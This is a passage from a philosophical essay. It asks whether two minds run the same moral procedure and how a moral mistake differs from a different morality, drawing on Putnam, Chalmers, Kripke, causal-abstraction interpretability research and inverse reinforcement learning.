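The best-known argument of this kind appears in an appendix to Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). Finite automata are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. According to the philosopher Oron Shagrir, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning any object affected by its surroundings, realizes every finite automaton. The proof works most directly for automata that take no input.

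Suppose a Rule judge that checks for a victim first has the surgeon's case built into it, so that it needs no input. It goes through three states, which we can call "ready", "victim found" and "forbidden". Over three minutes, a stone's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can give each of the stone's states one of the same three names.

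| Minute | State of the stone | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p<sub>1</sub> | ready | ready |
| 2 | p<sub>2</sub> | victim found | victim found |
| 3 | p<sub>3</sub> | forbidden | permitted |

The laws of physics take the stone from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub> to p<sub>3</sub>, so under the first mapping it goes through the Rule judge's states in the right order. (If an automaton returns to an earlier state, the mapping gives several states of the stone the same name.) Under the second mapping, the same stone runs the program of a judge who lets the surgeon operate. If running a procedure requires only such a mapping, then any two people run the same procedures, because everyone runs every procedure.

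### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a system implements an automaton only if it would make the right transitions from every state of the automaton, including states it never enters. A real Rule judge would have permitted the operation if it had used no victim. Putnam's mapping doesn't cover that possibility, because it includes only the states that the stone actually went through.

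He concedes that this isn't quite enough. An object that contains a clock and a dial can meet the requirement for any automaton without inputs, because we can match each combination of time and dial setting to one of the automaton's states. He therefore also requires the states to have parts. One part of the Rule judge's state records whether the act saves more people than it kills, and another records whether it uses a victim. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A stone has no part that we could alter to change the record about the victim without also changing the record about the numbers.

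In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop objects that any real run is finite and has one particular input. During it, the system goes through a single sequence of states, which a stone can match. Bishop was writing about consciousness, and it seems odd that what someone feels now should depend on transitions their brain never makes. The objection is much weaker for morality. When we ask what someone's morality is, we are partly asking about cases that have never come up, so matching one run is no better than agreeing on one actual case.

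Chalmers's conditions rule out the stone, but they don't guarantee a single answer. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. A simple electrical device shows how this could happen. It has two inputs, each at a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. One sensor sets the first input high if an act saves more people than it kills, and another sets the second high if the act uses no victim. Otherwise, each sensor sets its input low. In the surgeon's case, one input is high and the other is low, so the output is medium.

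| Voltages that count as "yes" | When the device permits an act | Verdict on the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| high only | both conditions hold, as for the Rule judge | forbidden |
| medium and high | at least one condition holds | permitted |

Both readings are correct for all nine combinations of inputs, so we can't choose between them by asking what the device would have done in other cases. But suppose the device controls the door to the operating room, and a medium voltage opens it. Then we have a good reason to count medium as permission. That reason comes from what the rest of the system does with the output, so we couldn't find it by studying the device alone.

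### Two calculators and a minus sign

A similar dispute arose in decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares present functional decision theory, which Soares also developed with Yudkowsky. Under this theory, agents should ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. Suppose you and an exact copy of you are in separate rooms, and each of you can either take $1 or give the other $3. Taking the dollar leaves you a dollar richer whatever your copy does. But if you both give, you each get $3, and if you both take, you each get $1. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, you should give, because you and your copy run the same algorithm and you therefore control both choices.

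This advice assumes there is a fact about which systems run the same algorithm. The philosopher William MacAskill challenged this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, it shows −5. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign calculator is running a different algorithm, which adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it is running the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that there is no fact about which algorithm either one runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs.

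One reply is that anyone who knows what the first calculator shows can work out what the second will show, whatever the sign means. A defender of functional decision theory may need only this. If your copy always did the opposite of what you did, you should take the dollar, because your copy would then give you $3 as well. The advice depends on how the two outputs are related, not on whether we call the algorithms the same.

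This reply works less well for morality. Imagine an Inverted judge that permits everything the Rule judge forbids and forbids everything it permits. We could predict each judge's verdicts perfectly from the other's, but nobody would say that they share a morality. (The reply also doesn't remove every difficulty in decision theory. An agent who asks what would happen if its function had a different output may be asking about a mathematical impossibility. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that this problem arises only under a strong assumption, which rarely holds for humans but may hold for artificial agents.)

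We could instead look at how people use the calculators. If a foreign shopkeeper reads "−5" and hands over five coins, the minus sign marks a positive number there. Similarly, if someone calls an act "forbidden" but does it without guilt, recommends it to friends and blames nobody for it, we would translate their "forbidden" as "permitted". MacAskill is right that the display alone doesn't settle which algorithm a calculator is running, but a mind's verdicts affect its conduct, its advice and its reactions to others. These effects limit how we can interpret the verdicts.

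### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks are a better place than brains to look for facts about procedures, because researchers can read and change any value inside a network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit. On a clock face the limit is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The networks used a limit of 59.

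Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. Both represented numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock, but they seemed to add them differently. In the clock method, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

The pizza method finds the point midway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, it is near the center of the circle, at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center, and each of the other answers has its own line. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza, and the network finds the answer by determining which slices the midpoint is in.

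This method fails for 10 and 4. They are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. The pizza network avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers limited it to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The clock network got every sum right with three circles. Both networks added correctly when complete.

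McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can work out 10 + 3 from remainders:

- Dividing by 3, 10 leaves 1 and 3 leaves 0, so the answer must leave 1. It is 1, 4, 7 or 10.
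- Dividing by 4, 10 leaves 2 and 3 leaves 3. These add up to 5, which leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9.

Only 1 is on both lists. We can't split 59 this way because it is prime, but the networks did something similar. Each group of neurons responded to numbers near the right answer on one circle, and only the right answer was near on every circle. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza methods to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their list of places to visit differently.

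A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim. They examined hundreds of networks, along with the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the pizza pattern in the first layer of neurons in both kinds. They conclude that the clock method, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

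McCracken and colleagues describe the networks at a coarser grain than Zhong and colleagues do, and both descriptions could be correct. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues were mistaken about what the clock network was doing, and choosing a different grain wouldn't correct the mistake. So at a given grain, there seems to be a fact about which procedure a network is running.

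### Causal abstraction

Many researchers who look for procedures in networks rely on a precise descendant of Chalmers's idea called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define implementation. Suppose L is a complicated system, such as a network, and H is a simple procedure. We need a mapping *τ* from states of L to states of H, and a mapping *ω* from interventions on L to interventions on H. L implements H if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

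*τ*(result of running L after *i*) = result of running H after *ω*(*i*).

For a system to count as running a procedure, changing the system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the procedure. Geiger and colleagues add that whether a system meets this condition depends on which mappings we allow between the system and the procedure.

Researchers often intervene by copying a value from one case to another. Suppose a network forbids the surgeon's operation, and one group of neurons seems to record whether the act uses a victim. We run the network on a case without a victim, save the values of those neurons, and insert them while the network is judging the surgeon. The Rule judge would permit the operation if we changed *u* to 0 and left the numbers unchanged. If the network is running the Rule judge's procedure, it should also permit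 the operation once the values are inserted.

The Infinite-price judge passes this test for the Rule judge's procedure. We translate a positive value of *s* − *k* as "saves more than it kills" and an infinite penalty as "uses a victim". The two judges then give the same verdict whichever of these values we copy from one case to another. A Rule judge that records only whether *s* is greater than *k* doesn't pass the test for the Infinite-price judge's procedure, because it has nothing we could translate into a number of lives.

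The match also fails if we can set the penalty to a value that no case produces. Setting it to 1,000 turns the Infinite-price judge into the Price judge, and no change to the Rule judge's record of *u* has the same effect. Whether the Infinite-price judge runs the Rule judge's procedure therefore depends on which interventions we allow.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these pick out a single explanation. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR with simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check each input separately to see whether it is the only 1.

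The researchers first tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network. Both fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its neurons. They then reversed the order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

Many of these explanations differ only in where they locate an algorithm. Two minds could share a morality even if different neurons recorded that an act uses a victim. But two different algorithms also passed the same test in the same network, so passing it doesn't show which one the network was running.

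In the experiments, larger networks left more room for rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 by the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the researchers found no further significant decrease after four tasks. Minds that do many things may therefore have fewer rival explanations, but all of these networks were tiny, and it is hard to say how the results apply to a brain or a large language model.

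Méloux and colleagues also question whether we need a unique explanation. If two explanations both let us predict and control a network, we could use either. This is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who claims that two people share a morality because their procedures are the same.

### Mappings that do too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a modern counterpart of Putnam's result. If we allow arbitrarily complicated mappings, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

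- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer can take on values that lead to any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof covers only interventions that insert values the network could produce from some input, but these are the ones researchers normally use. Chalmers's appeal to what a system would do in other circumstances therefore isn't enough to prevent triviality. The mapping can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform, just as whoever named the stone's states had to know the verdict in advance.

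The fifth condition turned out to be unnecessary in experiments. One task was to read that Juana and Kristi had found a mango and that Kristi had given it away, and then say who received it. Sutter and colleagues used complicated mappings to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models that could not do the task.

One of two natural ways to restrict the mappings is to require that they work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that hadn't appeared in its training, it did badly. Geiger and colleagues also think questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

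The other is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers use linear ones, which can rotate and stretch a network's internal values but not recombine them in more complicated ways. The theorem doesn't apply to linear mappings, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that they can mislead too. The researchers looked for the step of carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, as it added two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 doesn't. Copying the absence of a carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a linear mapping produced changes of this kind. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the mapping had identified, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently made little use of those dimensions, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted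 part.

The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that recorded whether a sum needed a carry and another that could push the answer up or down by ten. The same could happen with moral judgments. Suppose a network records the victim's sex but doesn't use it to reach a verdict, and some other direction pushes its verdicts toward "forbidden". A mapping that joins the two could make the network appear to treat killing women as worse than killing men. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that we can't tell from agreement under interventions where a system represents each part of a procedure.

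### Can we justify the restrictions?

A claim that two moral minds run the same procedure is therefore incomplete until we specify how finely to describe the procedures and which mappings to allow. The claim would be circular if we could make these choices only by first deciding which minds share a morality.

Most of the restrictions on mappings don't have this problem. A mapping should cover cases that haven't come up, match separate considerations to separate parts, and work on cases that we didn't use to find it. Deleting the parts it identifies should usually change the mind's verdicts. We would want all of this from an account of how a bird navigates, and these restrictions are enough to exclude the stone, the untrained language models and probably the false carry.

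The restriction on how we translate verdicts is more specific to morality. To exclude the Inverted judge, we must assume that forbidding an act is normally connected with avoiding it, advising against it or blaming those who do it. People disagree about how close this connection is, and someone who gives in to temptation shows that it isn't perfect. But two people could accept the assumption and still disagree about whether the Rule judge and the Price judge share a morality, so it doesn't settle the question in advance.

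The grain is harder to justify in this way. The Infinite-price judge runs the Rule judge's procedure if we allow only changes that some case could produce, but not if we can also adjust the penalty. One reason to allow the adjustment is that it helps us predict how the judge would learn from experience. But this is a reason to count the difference between the judges as moral only if we already think that how a mind would learn is part of its morality. Someone who thinks a morality consists of the considerations a mind now responds to could accept the same predictions and still choose the coarser grain.

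This need not be a problem for someone with a particular purpose, because the purpose can determine the standard, as Blass and colleagues expected for algorithms. It is more of a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants "right" to name one computation regardless of anyone's purposes. Suppose Bob's and Sally's procedures match at a coarse grain and differ at a fine one. Then whether they disagree about abortion or are talking about different things depends on the grain. Yudkowsky could say that the meaning of "right" includes the correct grain, but he would then need a reason to think that it includes the same grain for both Bob and Sally.

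## How can a mistake be told apart from a different morality?

A calculator shows 1959 for 19 × 103. The correct product is 1957, so most people would say the calculator has made a mistake. But we could also say it has correctly computed some other function, which gives 1959 for these two numbers. Bob and Sally's dispute about abortion allows the same two descriptions. Either one of them has misapplied a morality they share, or each has correctly applied a different one.

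In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a calculator with a transistor that had been hit by a cosmic ray. The damaged calculator still obeys the laws of physics, and its particles can't make errors. On his account, we call its answer wrong because the calculator departed from the idealized question we had in mind, "What is 19 × 103?" He accepts that it now implements a different computation. He adds that if each of a hundred calculators has a 10% chance of error, no single one can serve as the standard. Their agreement is strong evidence about the idealized answer, but it doesn't define that answer.

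One reader noticed that we can check arithmetic without relying on calculators, but we seem able to check a moral verdict only against the verdicts of other minds. If 90% of calculators gave 1967 for 103 × 19, we could lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles, count 1957, and discover that the majority was wrong.

### Which question did Bob have in mind?

The calculator's user decides which question it is supposed to answer, but nobody decides this for Bob. Chappell therefore asked Yudkowsky what determines which idealized computation a person refers to. What would differ between a world where Bob and Sally mean the same thing but one of them miscalculates and a world where they mean different things?

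Another reader suggested that Bob refers to whatever computation his brain performs when he wonders what he should do. Chappell replied that the physical facts fit many computations, depending on how we abstract and idealize, so this doesn't settle which one Bob refers to. Even if we knew exactly which procedure Bob's brain runs, we would still have to decide which parts belong to his morality and which interfere with it. A complete description of Bob includes whatever produces his mistakes, just as a complete description of the damaged calculator includes the damaged transistor.

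Perhaps a mistake is a verdict that a person would correct if someone pointed out the problem. Chappell objected that this definition makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. Suppose Bob believes that killing something is wrong only if it can feel pain, that a two-week-old embryo can't feel pain, and that killing the embryo is wrong. Suppose also that no argument would ever change his mind. Under this definition, the contradiction seems to be part of Bob's morality, which he is computing perfectly. Chappell thinks that Bob is mistaken even if only brain surgery could change his mind. Chappell also objected that a person's corrections could depend on the order in which they hear arguments.

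A defender could idealize further and ask what Bob would conclude if he reasoned consistently. In a comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky said that extrapolating someone's morality should involve more than asking what a superintelligence could persuade them of. But Bob could become consistent by giving up any one of his three beliefs, so consistency alone doesn't determine which one is mistaken. Chappell thinks morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents. This lets him say that stubborn people are wrong, but he then has to explain what makes an agent fully reasonable.

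### Plus and quus

Kripke raised the same problem about arithmetic in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic lets you consult every fact about your mind and behavior, then asks which of them makes it true that you meant plus, not how you know what you meant. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models. It holds that past use can explain why a model uses a word correctly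 in contexts close to its training data, but doesn't justify assuming that the word keeps its meaning in arbitrarily distant ones.

Dispositions separate the Rule judge from the Price judge, because the two would respond differently to a catastrophe even if none ever comes. But even if you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, your dispositions don't extend to numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so they fit both addition and a version of quus that differs from it only for those numbers.

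People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who never carries when he adds and therefore says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith is adding badly, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly computing a function that resembles addition without carrying.

Mistakes matter much more for morality than limits on the size of numbers, since few moral problems are too long to read. Marta, for example, says that it is always wrong to use a victim, and she forbids the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. But she doesn't object when a drug company saves five people by secretly testing a fatal drug on a villager on another continent. Suppose we ask her about 100 acts that use a victim and save more people than they kill. She forbids all 60 in which the victim is nearby and permits all 40 in which the victim is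 far away. Marta may resemble Smith and fail to apply her rule to distant people, or distance may matter in her morality, whatever she says.

### Clear-headed dispositions

Jared Warren has tried to save the appeal to dispositions by counting only how a person stably responds in normal situations, as Reiland (2024) explains in *Rule-Following II*. A response is stable if checking and rechecking produces it again, and a situation is normal if nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering with the person's thinking. If Smith forgets to carry only when he is tired, 28 is a mistake. If he also forgets when he is rested and checks his work, the account seems to imply that he isn't adding.

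Marta permits the drug test when she is sober and well rested, so by this standard she isn't making a mistake. But suppose she would forbid it after spending an afternoon with the villager. We then have to decide whether the afternoon would help her see what is at stake or bias her judgment through sympathy. People agree that exhaustion is bad for arithmetic, but they disagree about whether sympathy, anger and detachment help or harm moral judgment, and that disagreement is partly moral.

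Reiland reports a more general objection from Andrea Guardo, called the Privilege problem. Marta has dispositions for when she is tired and for when she is rested, and all are equally real. Warren has to explain why only some of them determine what she means. He can't say that the others lead to mistakes, because his theory is supposed to explain what a mistake is.

### Simpler rules

David Lewis thought that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit what a person does, the most natural is correct. He thought addition is favored over quus regardless of anyone's dispositions, because answering 5 to 68 plus 57 would depart from how you went on before, and nothing in you amounts to an intention to do something different. Paul Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.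 Kripke objected to appeals to simplicity, arguing that you don't work out what you mean by "plus" by looking for the simplest hypothesis about your past behavior.

Simplicity rules out many absurd interpretations of Marta, such as that her ban on using victims expires next Thursday. It helps less with interpretations that people would take seriously.

| What Marta's morality permits | Conditions it checks | Verdicts that become mistakes |
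|---|---|---|
| acts that save more people than they kill | 1 | 60 |
| the same, unless they use a victim | 2 | 40 |
| the same, unless they use a victim who is nearby | 3 | 0 |

To choose a row, we have to decide how many mistakes to accept in return for a simpler rule. If we care most about simplicity, we conclude that Marta believes in saving the greater number and makes a mistake whenever the victim is close to her, which is the opposite of what she says about herself. If we care most about fitting her verdicts, she makes no mistakes. A complicated rule is not always a sign of error. Many people would allow a doctor to take a kidney from a willing donor but not from an unwilling one, and nobody thinks the exception for consent is a mistake.

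### The community's standard

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, stops looking for a fact about the individual that determines what he means. We may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, particularly in easy cases, and if he seems to follow our procedure even when he makes mistakes. This practice is useful because it lets us tell a grocer who will count out five apples as we would from one who might do something bizarre.

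If Marta's neighbors condemn the drug test, they can say that she has misapplied a rule they all share. But if they all ignore distant victims too, nobody can correct her. And if agreement sets the standard, an opponent of slavery in a society that accepts it would seem to be mistaken.

A more careful version uses the community only to decide whether people mean the same thing. The opponent of slavery agrees with her neighbors that murder, theft and cruelty are wrong, so they all mean the same thing by "wrong" and can argue about where it applies. This gives Yudkowsky part of what he wants, because Bob and Sally can have a real disagreement, but it gives no way to tell which of them is mistaken.

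Another view is that facts about meaning are basic and need no explanation in other terms. Chappell mentioned a similar possibility, that there are brute facts about which idealization of a brain is the right one. Kripke called this kind of answer desperate. It would at least be surprising if Marta's attitude to villagers depended on a fact that no study of her brain, behavior or society could reveal.

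### Splitting behavior into values and planning

Machine learning researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes what someone does and tries to infer the person's reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Most methods assume that the person chooses well, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we can infer without that assumption.

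They describe a person with three objects:

- a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation
- a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants
- a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's rationality and biases.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a person whose policy is π if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will do. Even so, any reward function fits any policy, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

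Suppose a surgeon can either operate, killing one patient to save five, or refrain, and that she refrains. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for operating | Reward for refraining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 0 | 1 | chooses the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | 0 | −1 | chooses the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | refrains whatever the rewards are |

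The surgeon may refrain because she wants to, because she wants to operate but always does the opposite of what she wants, or by reflex, without wanting anything. We can extend each explanation to every choice in her life. Then none of her choices are mistakes under the fully rational explanation, while all of them are under the anti-rational one.

This restates the question about Marta. She has a different morality if her unconcern for distant victims is part of her reward function, but she makes mistakes if it is part of her planner. We can't tell which from her behavior alone, even if we know all of it.

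### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

We might hope to exclude the anti-rational surgeon by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the surgeon's policy has 10,000 lines, and that applying a planner to a reward function takes one more line. Then any planner and reward function that fit her must total at least 9,999 lines, because otherwise we could combine them into a shorter program for the policy.

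The three explanations in the table are very close to this minimum. Each consists of the program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and choose the highest reward". They are among the simplest explanations because they contain almost nothing except the behavior they are supposed to explain.

The explanation most people would give is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behavior are biases and how strong they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted would need to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, so the details depend on who gives the account.

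Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. We can take the sensible explanation of the person's behavior, reverse the sign of every reward, and instruct the planner to reverse the signs again before it starts. The behavior is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two limits to their argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. They therefore restrict the claim to reasonable languages, but nobody has precisely defined what makes a language reasonable. Second, they support the claim that the sensible explanation is longer with examples like the one about chocolate, not with a proof. But the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on that claim, and it is enough by itself to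 show that simplicity won't recover what a person values.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions.

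### What further assumptions achieve

Later research has mostly studied how much an observer can learn after making assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering how to get what they want. If we assume only that a person's choices become, on average, about as good as the best available option, we can eventually learn which option is best for them, but not necessarily how much better it is. If we also assume that people choose an option less often the worse it is, their choices also reveal how much better or worse the options are. For a moral judge, the first assumption would let us learn that the judge won't let the surgeon operate, and adding the second could help us learn how heavily the judge counts using a victim against an action.

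Economists have a similar difficulty separating beliefs from preferences. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different combinations of what people want, what they expect to happen and how much they discount the future can produce the same behavior. Someone who won't pay for flood defenses may not care about future residents, or may think the defenses won't work.

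Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result of this kind about people who misperceive what happens to them. Someone choosing repeatedly among slot machines might mistake half of each machine's failures for wins, so that a machine that pays out 20% of the time seems to pay out 60% of the time. This player's choices are exactly like those of an accurate player whose machines really pay out at the rates the first player perceives. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which player is which.

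An observer who can interfere may do better. If the observer makes one machine fail many times in a row, an accurate player will give up on it, while a player with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favorite machine, will keep playing. The test doesn't work for every bias, because someone who overlooks some wins but notices every failure will react to the failures just as an accurate player does. Biechy and colleagues also assume that both players learn and choose in the same sensible way apart from the bias, so the intervention identifies a mistake only if we have already assumed most of the planner.

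Another option is to leave the question open and act cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call all the reward functions that fit the evidence the "feasible set", and recommend the action whose worst result across that set is least bad. Suppose Marta's assistant has to decide whether to help the drug company on her behalf. If distant victims matter to Marta, helping is worse than refusing by 10 units. If they don't, refusing is worse by 4. The assistant should refuse, because it then risks losing 4 units instead of 10.

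This works because we have already excluded most explanations. If the assistant also had to consider the exact opposite of Marta's apparent values, refusing could be worse by 10 units too, and caution would no longer favor either choice. So we have to make assumptions, and they can be useful. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modeling people's systematic irrationality can reveal their preferences better than assuming they are rational. But we can't tell from the method itself when an assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't decide the way a model assumes, the model still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

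### Looking inside

All of these results concern observers who see only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which it helps to look inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, so he can beat her only with one unlikely hand. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has estimated her chances from the cards, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has inferred from his confidence that he will win.

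| | Alice wants to win | Alice wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence she uses | the cards | Bob's behavior |
| She calls if her estimated chance of winning is | above 50% | below 50% |

Alice's action is the same in both columns, but the procedures behind it differ. Anyone who could read her procedure could tell what she wanted, provided they knew which of her internal states stood for the cards and which for Bob's behavior.

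June Ku developed a detailed proposal along these lines. Ku imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm made up of beliefs, preferences and rules for using them. The algorithm must mirror the brain's causal structure, roughly as in Chalmers's account of implementation. Among those that do, the AI favors algorithms that best compress the brain's behavior and give the most charitable interpretation of the person, as someone who is coherent and takes sensible means to their ends.

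The AI then works out what the person's concepts refer to and expresses the person's values in terms of events in the world, so that it can compare them with other people's. Looking only at the existing things a concept refers to would miss some differences in meaning. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" refer to the same animals, though they are different concepts. Ku therefore also gives each concept an intension in the philosopher's sense, which specifies what it would refer to in other possible worlds.

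Whether a value is a mistake depends on the person's own standards for deciding what to value. The AI simulates many ways in which the person's brain could develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy these standards. Changes caused by anything else, such as noise, bias or mere association, count as distortions. When a critic objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, Ku answered that the person's own higher standards determine which it is.

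### Is charity a moral standard?

Ku's conditions rule out the strangest explanations of the surgeon's choice. If her brain contains states that represent the patients and affect her choice, she isn't refraining by reflex. Charity rules out the anti-rational explanation that she always defeats her own purposes.

But charity doesn't favor the intuitive explanation over the fully rational one, on which the surgeon wants to do exactly what she does, because no explanation could make her more successful at getting what she wants. By this standard, the most charitable view of Marta is that she doesn't care about distant victims and never makes a mistake. To conclude that she does make mistakes, we would need evidence from her brain. For example, a single state might register that an act uses a victim and lead her to forbid it, and distance might merely prevent that state from becoming active.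 Our conclusion would then rest mostly on this causal structure and much less on charity.

Charity as Ku describes it doesn't require the AI to assume that people have decent aims, and a coherent murderer would satisfy it as well as a coherent nurse. To that extent, it doesn't bring in a moral standard. But coherence includes treating similar cases alike, and people disagree about which cases are similar. Someone who thinks distance is morally irrelevant will find Marta inconsistent, while someone who thinks we owe more to those near us won't. To interpret her charitably, an AI has to take a side or use her own standards. If her standards are also inconsistent, as Bob's beliefs were, the AI has to choose among them.

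Another commenter suggested that people's preferences are part of our model of them and aren't simply in the brain. Ku replied that physical states really are beliefs or desires if they play the right role. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that Marta has values, but it doesn't settle which of her habits count as values. The commenter then asked who is supposed to find one interpretation a better explanation than another. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in Marta's brain wouldn't need beliefs or values to explain what she does, so any preference for explanations that include them must come from us.

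### The pill

Yudkowsky's test of whether psychopaths share our moral frame of reference is whether they themselves would choose a cure if fully informed. He said that he would take a pill to repair his own ability to care about other people if he learned that it was damaged. If a psychopath would do the same, that person's present indifference is a kind of mistake. Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill whatever anyone told them.

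A reader, whom others addressed as Sebastian Hagen, asked about the reverse case in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Suppose some ordinary people would choose to become psychopaths if they could. Do they share a moral frame of reference with psychopaths who would refuse the cure? If the test works in both directions, it gives these results:

| The person now | The choice they would make if fully informed | Whose morality they share |
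|---|---|---|
| cares about others | keep caring | ours |
| doesn't care about others | start caring | ours |
| doesn't care about others | stay the same | the psychopath's |
| cares about others | stop caring | the psychopath's |

The last row is hard to accept. It describes someone who may be kind and honest all their life, and who condemns cruelty as firmly as anyone else, only because nobody ever offers them the pill. It may also describe many people. One reader expected that many would take the pill if it had few social consequences, and another thought even more would if they saw it as self-protection.

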